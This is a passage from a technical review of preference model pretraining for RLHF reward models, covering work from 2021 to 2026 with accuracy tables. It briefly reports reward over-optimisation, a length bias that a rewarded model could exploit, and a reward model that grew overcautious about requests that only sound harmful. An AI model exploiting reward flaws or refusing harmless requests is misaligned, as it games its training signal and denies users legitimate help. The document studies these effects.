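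Every test set came from the same collection as its fine-tuning data. The results therefore show how quickly a model learns a given kind of comparison, but not how well it judges unfamiliar texts. RLHF produces such texts, and a bias that barely affects average accuracy can become serious when a language model is rewarded for exploiting it. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time if it was shorter than the original, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. PMP could strengthen this bias towards length, because voters also tend to favour longer answers, or weaken it, because the model sees far more comparisons.

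Askell and colleagues measured the gains from PMP only in the accuracy of the preference models, because they did not train any assistant by RLHF in the 2021 paper. A direct test of whether PMP improves an assistant would have been to train two assistants by RLHF, one using a preference model with PMP and one using a preference model without it, and have people compare their answers.

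## Who has used the method since, and have the gains held up?

### Early use at Anthropic and Alibaba

Four months after the 2021 paper, Bai and colleagues used preference model pretraining in the preference models that trained Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. They kept the 2021 settings and the same three public data sources, then fine-tuned on about 160,000 choices crowdworkers made between pairs of replies. In one test, crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

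All their preference models went through PMP, so the assistant's success doesn't show how much PMP contributed. The contribution may have been small. The 2021 gains had already shrunk between 500 and 5,000 fine-tuning pairs, and Bai and colleagues had far more than that. For models fine-tuned only on helpfulness, they fitted a formula for accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

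where P is the number of parameters and D the number of fine-tuning comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, each doubling of D adds about 1 percentage point, close to what Stiennon and colleagues had gained on summaries without PMP. The tasks differ, but the similarity suggests that PMP gives a preference model a head start and doesn't make each later comparison more useful.

PMP didn't prevent over-optimisation either. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fine-tuned one preference model on each half, and trained assistants to score highly on the first model while also scoring them with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Both models had been through PMP, so this test couldn't detect mistakes both had learned from forum votes.

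On three test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest preference model also confidently preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One misleading answer put the total number of electors in American presidential elections at 270 (there are 538, and 270 is a majority). Bai and colleagues noted that people had written the bad answer, whereas the fine-tuning data contained only replies by models. But the model had already been trained on millions of human-written texts during PMP. Forum voters probably reward thorough answers more often than admissions of ignorance, so PMP may have made this error more likely.

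In 2023, Alibaba's Qwen team used PMP, under that name, to train the reward models behind its first chat models. After PMP alone, a reward model chose the better text in 69.6% of OpenAI's summary comparisons and 76.5% of one set of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Fine-tuning on Qwen's own comparisons raised accuracy on Qwen's two test sets from 62.7% to 74.8% and from 61.6% to 69.7%. It lowered accuracy on that Anthropic set to 74.0% and on another Anthropic set from 65.4% to 64.6%, and changed accuracy on three other public sets by less than half a point.

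These figures fit the idea that PMP teaches a reward model general judgement, and that fine-tuning adapts it to one developer's preferences but makes it perform slightly worse elsewhere. But the Qwen team didn't list the comparisons it used for PMP, and some may have resembled Anthropic's. It also gave no results for a reward model fine-tuned without PMP.

### Learning from code instead of votes

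*CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with and without preference model pretraining. The team wanted reward models that could judge mathematical and logical reasoning. The web has few ready-made comparisons of that kind, so they generated their own from computer code.

Yu and colleagues start with code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A language model with 6.7 billion parameters reads a piece of code and describes what it does. The same model then writes new code from the description, and so does a weaker model with 1.3 billion parameters. The stronger model's version counts as the better one. They produced 19 billion tokens of training data this way without asking anyone to vote.

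The labels rest on the assumption that the stronger model writes better code. When the researchers had GPT-4o judge a sample, it agreed with the labels about 75% of the time. The versions labelled better averaged 195 tokens and those labelled worse averaged 190, so favouring longer code would do little to help a reward model match the labels.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2 models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on reasoning problems. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on unseen pairs, without and with PMP.

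| Test pairs | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions | 72.3 → 81.9 | 87.8 → 92.7 |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 75.8 → 79.4 | 86.2 → 87.4 |
| LogiQA 2.0 (logical reasoning) | 75.4 → 77.7 | 82.6 → 84.4 |

The smaller model gained more, whereas in 2021 only models above about a billion parameters had benefited. Yu and colleagues also reported that a reward model with PMP, fine-tuned on 500 samples, matched one without PMP that was fine-tuned on 40,000. This 80-fold saving has the same weakness as the 2021 figures for 500 pairs, because at 64 pairs per step, 500 pairs give a new scoring head only about eight training steps.

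*CodePMP* supports the 2021 decision to combine two losses. With the preference loss alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose a correct solution from 256 candidates for 36.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The figure was 37.2% with the language-modelling loss alone and 41.0% with both. Combining the losses also gave the best results in the other seven settings tested.

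Choosing from more candidates sometimes lowered accuracy. When a stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the MATH solutions, a reward model without PMP chose a correct one 79.8% of the time from 4 candidates but only 75.2% from 256. A larger pool gives a reward model more chances to choose a wrong solution that looks right. With PMP, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.8%, a drop about half as large.

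Yu and colleagues also compared their code pairs with pairs mined from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. The code pairs gave better results on mathematics, especially when the reward model had many solutions to choose from. Mathematical solutions are right or wrong, so this comparison doesn't show which source is better for training a model to predict what readers like.

In the researchers' tests on chat, summaries and safety, eight of ten scores rose with PMP and two fell. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chat rose from 49.7% to 94.1%. But many of the scores without PMP were close to or below the 50% expected from guessing. Those reward models had learned very little about the tasks, so the improvements are hard to interpret.

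### Fifteen million votes

In 2025, Wang and colleagues again used forum votes to train preference models, with much more data and larger models. After finding that preference models learned more from Stack Exchange than from Reddit or Quora, they collected about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and used them to train WorldPM, a set of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

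Wang and colleagues wrote that they were following Anthropic's "binary" approach, but what they describe isn't what Askell and colleagues meant by the word. Each WorldPM pair sets an answer with more net votes above one with fewer, which is a ranked comparison in the 2021 terminology. Wang and colleagues describe no GOOD and BAD labels, and the only loss they give is the preference loss. They may have used "binary" to mean a choice between two texts.

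As described, WorldPM resembles the version of PMP that did worse in 2021. Its success suggests that the earlier result doesn't hold for every model and dataset, but Wang and colleagues changed too much at once to show why. They used newer and larger models, and about 10,000 pairs per training step instead of 512. They didn't test whether binarisation or a language-modelling loss would have improved their results further.

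To see what the votes taught, they measured the preference loss on three kinds of comparison as training went on:

- **Flawed answers.** Some answers contained planted factual errors, or were well written but incomplete or off the subject. The loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- **Facts and correctness.** These pairs tested coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The 72-billion model improved on all of them. The 7-billion model improved on some but got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
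- **Personal preference.** These labels came from Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4. More training data didn't reduce the loss at any size.

The last result is surprising for a model trained on millions of people's votes. Wang and colleagues suspected that WorldPM and some of the judges differed on style, because WorldPM relied less on length as it trained, while some judges favour long answers. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests. But training on more votes still didn't help, so length and formatting can't be the whole explanation.

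The researchers also used WorldPM to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two tests in which a language model judges which answer is better. The best amount of training data depended on the judge. On AlpacaEval, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after training on only 0.6 million preference pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for concise answers, its results kept improving until 10 million.

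### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with WorldPM

Unlike Askell and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on separate benchmarks. They fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with WorldPM, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
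|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Well-written wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena choices (PPE-Human) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

Wang and colleagues reported these changes as relative percentages, which look larger than changes in percentage points. For example, they reported the rise from 60.8% to 69.3% on code as 14%, though it is 8.5 percentage points.

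The benefit shrank as the fine-tuning set grew, as it had in 2021. Of the 18 reward-model tests, WorldPM lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs, five after 100,000 and seven after 800,000. Most of these falls were small, and many were in safety or chat. Accuracy on safety tests may have fallen because WorldPM became more cautious as it trained. It still recognised harmful requests, but got worse at judging replies to requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

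The results also support the claim that PMP saves labels. A model fine-tuned from WorldPM on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs beat a model fine-tuned without WorldPM on UltraFeedback's 100,000 pairs on 16 of the 18 tests. When neither model used WorldPM, the one fine-tuned on the smaller set won on only five. The two sets also differ in quality, so the comparison can't show exactly how many labels PMP saves. On most tests, the model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs with WorldPM still did worse than one fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs without it.

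Wang and colleagues also trained an assistant using preference models with and without the extra stage, an experiment missing from the 2021 work. They fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter preference models on Alibaba's own comparisons, only one of which started from WorldPM. They then used each model to train QwQ-32B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

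| In-house test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |

Alibaba's researchers report gains of 4% to 8% in their summary, a range that fits three of the five results. On public tests, the assistant gained 2.1 points on Arena Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval. All eight scores improved, including the one for creative writing, where no simple rule can check quality. But the in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, so they depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers gave no margins of error and didn't have people compare the two assistants.

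### Where the method stands now

Wang and colleagues think reward models are needed for less than when PMP appeared. Besides automatic checks of mathematics and code, developers can now use searches to help check facts and have a language model compare an answer with a reference. That leaves reward models mainly to judge subjective qualities. This is a problem for PMP, because training WorldPM on more votes didn't improve its performance on subjective preference. For subjective tasks, the researchers recommend better ways of collecting and modelling preferences rather than more pretraining data.

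Some developers train reward models on human preferences without PMP. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trains for one pass on human preference pairs. Unlike the plain language models Anthropic used in 2021, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. That earlier training may supply some of the general judgement that PMP was meant to teach.

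In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues kept the extra stage but replaced the votes with answers collected from many language models. They trained a reward model called POLAR to score pairs of answers from the same model higher than pairs from different models. This teaches POLAR to recognise how similar two answers are, without deciding which is better. The researchers then fine-tuned it on answers that people had ranked. During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores each new answer by comparing it with a good reference answer.

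Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several reward models and averaged its results on 20 benchmarks. The average rose from 47.4 to 49.6 with a version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and to 56.3 with the 7-billion-parameter POLAR. WorldPM still did better than all four conventional reward models in the comparison, with Llama and with three other assistants, but it was also much larger.

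POLAR has an advantage in this comparison because it is given a reference answer during reinforcement learning and WorldPM isn't. Dou and colleagues measured the effect of this advantage with another assistant, InternLM3-8B, by removing first the pretraining and then the reference from the 7-billion-parameter POLAR.

| Reward model | Assistant's average score |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 56.5 |
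| Fine-tuning only | 59.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reference answers | 60.8 |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reference answers | 63.2 |

Pretraining therefore added 2.4 points, and the references added about 1. The researchers also found that POLAR without pretraining predicted human preferences competitively but was clearly worse for training assistants. Askell and colleagues had measured only how well their models predicted preferences, so their tests may have understated or overstated PMP's practical value.

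Real conversations between people and chatbots are now another large source of human reactions, besides votes. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on these conversations without asking annotators to compare replies. Its models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, outperformed some reward models with 70 billion. Companies that run popular chatbots have a growing supply of such conversations, which are closer to an assistant's work than answers on a programming forum are.

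The most recent work uses almost no human judgements of quality. Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a text reward model to score the real continuation of a web page above continuations taken from other pages. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, extended the idea to images. They took captions from the web and changed a detail in each, such as the colour of a fence, then trained a small scoring head to prefer the original. They kept the underlying model fixed and used human labels only to choose which of its layers the head should use. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the head scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text.

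Li and colleagues also tried using captions written by a model as the worse texts, much as Askell and colleagues had done with Reddit comments. The head trained this way scored 36% on another benchmark, which is below chance. When it chose among several captions for a picture, it consistently favoured those that mentioned more objects missing from the picture. It had learned to tell human from machine writing, which made its choices worse when all the captions came from a machine.
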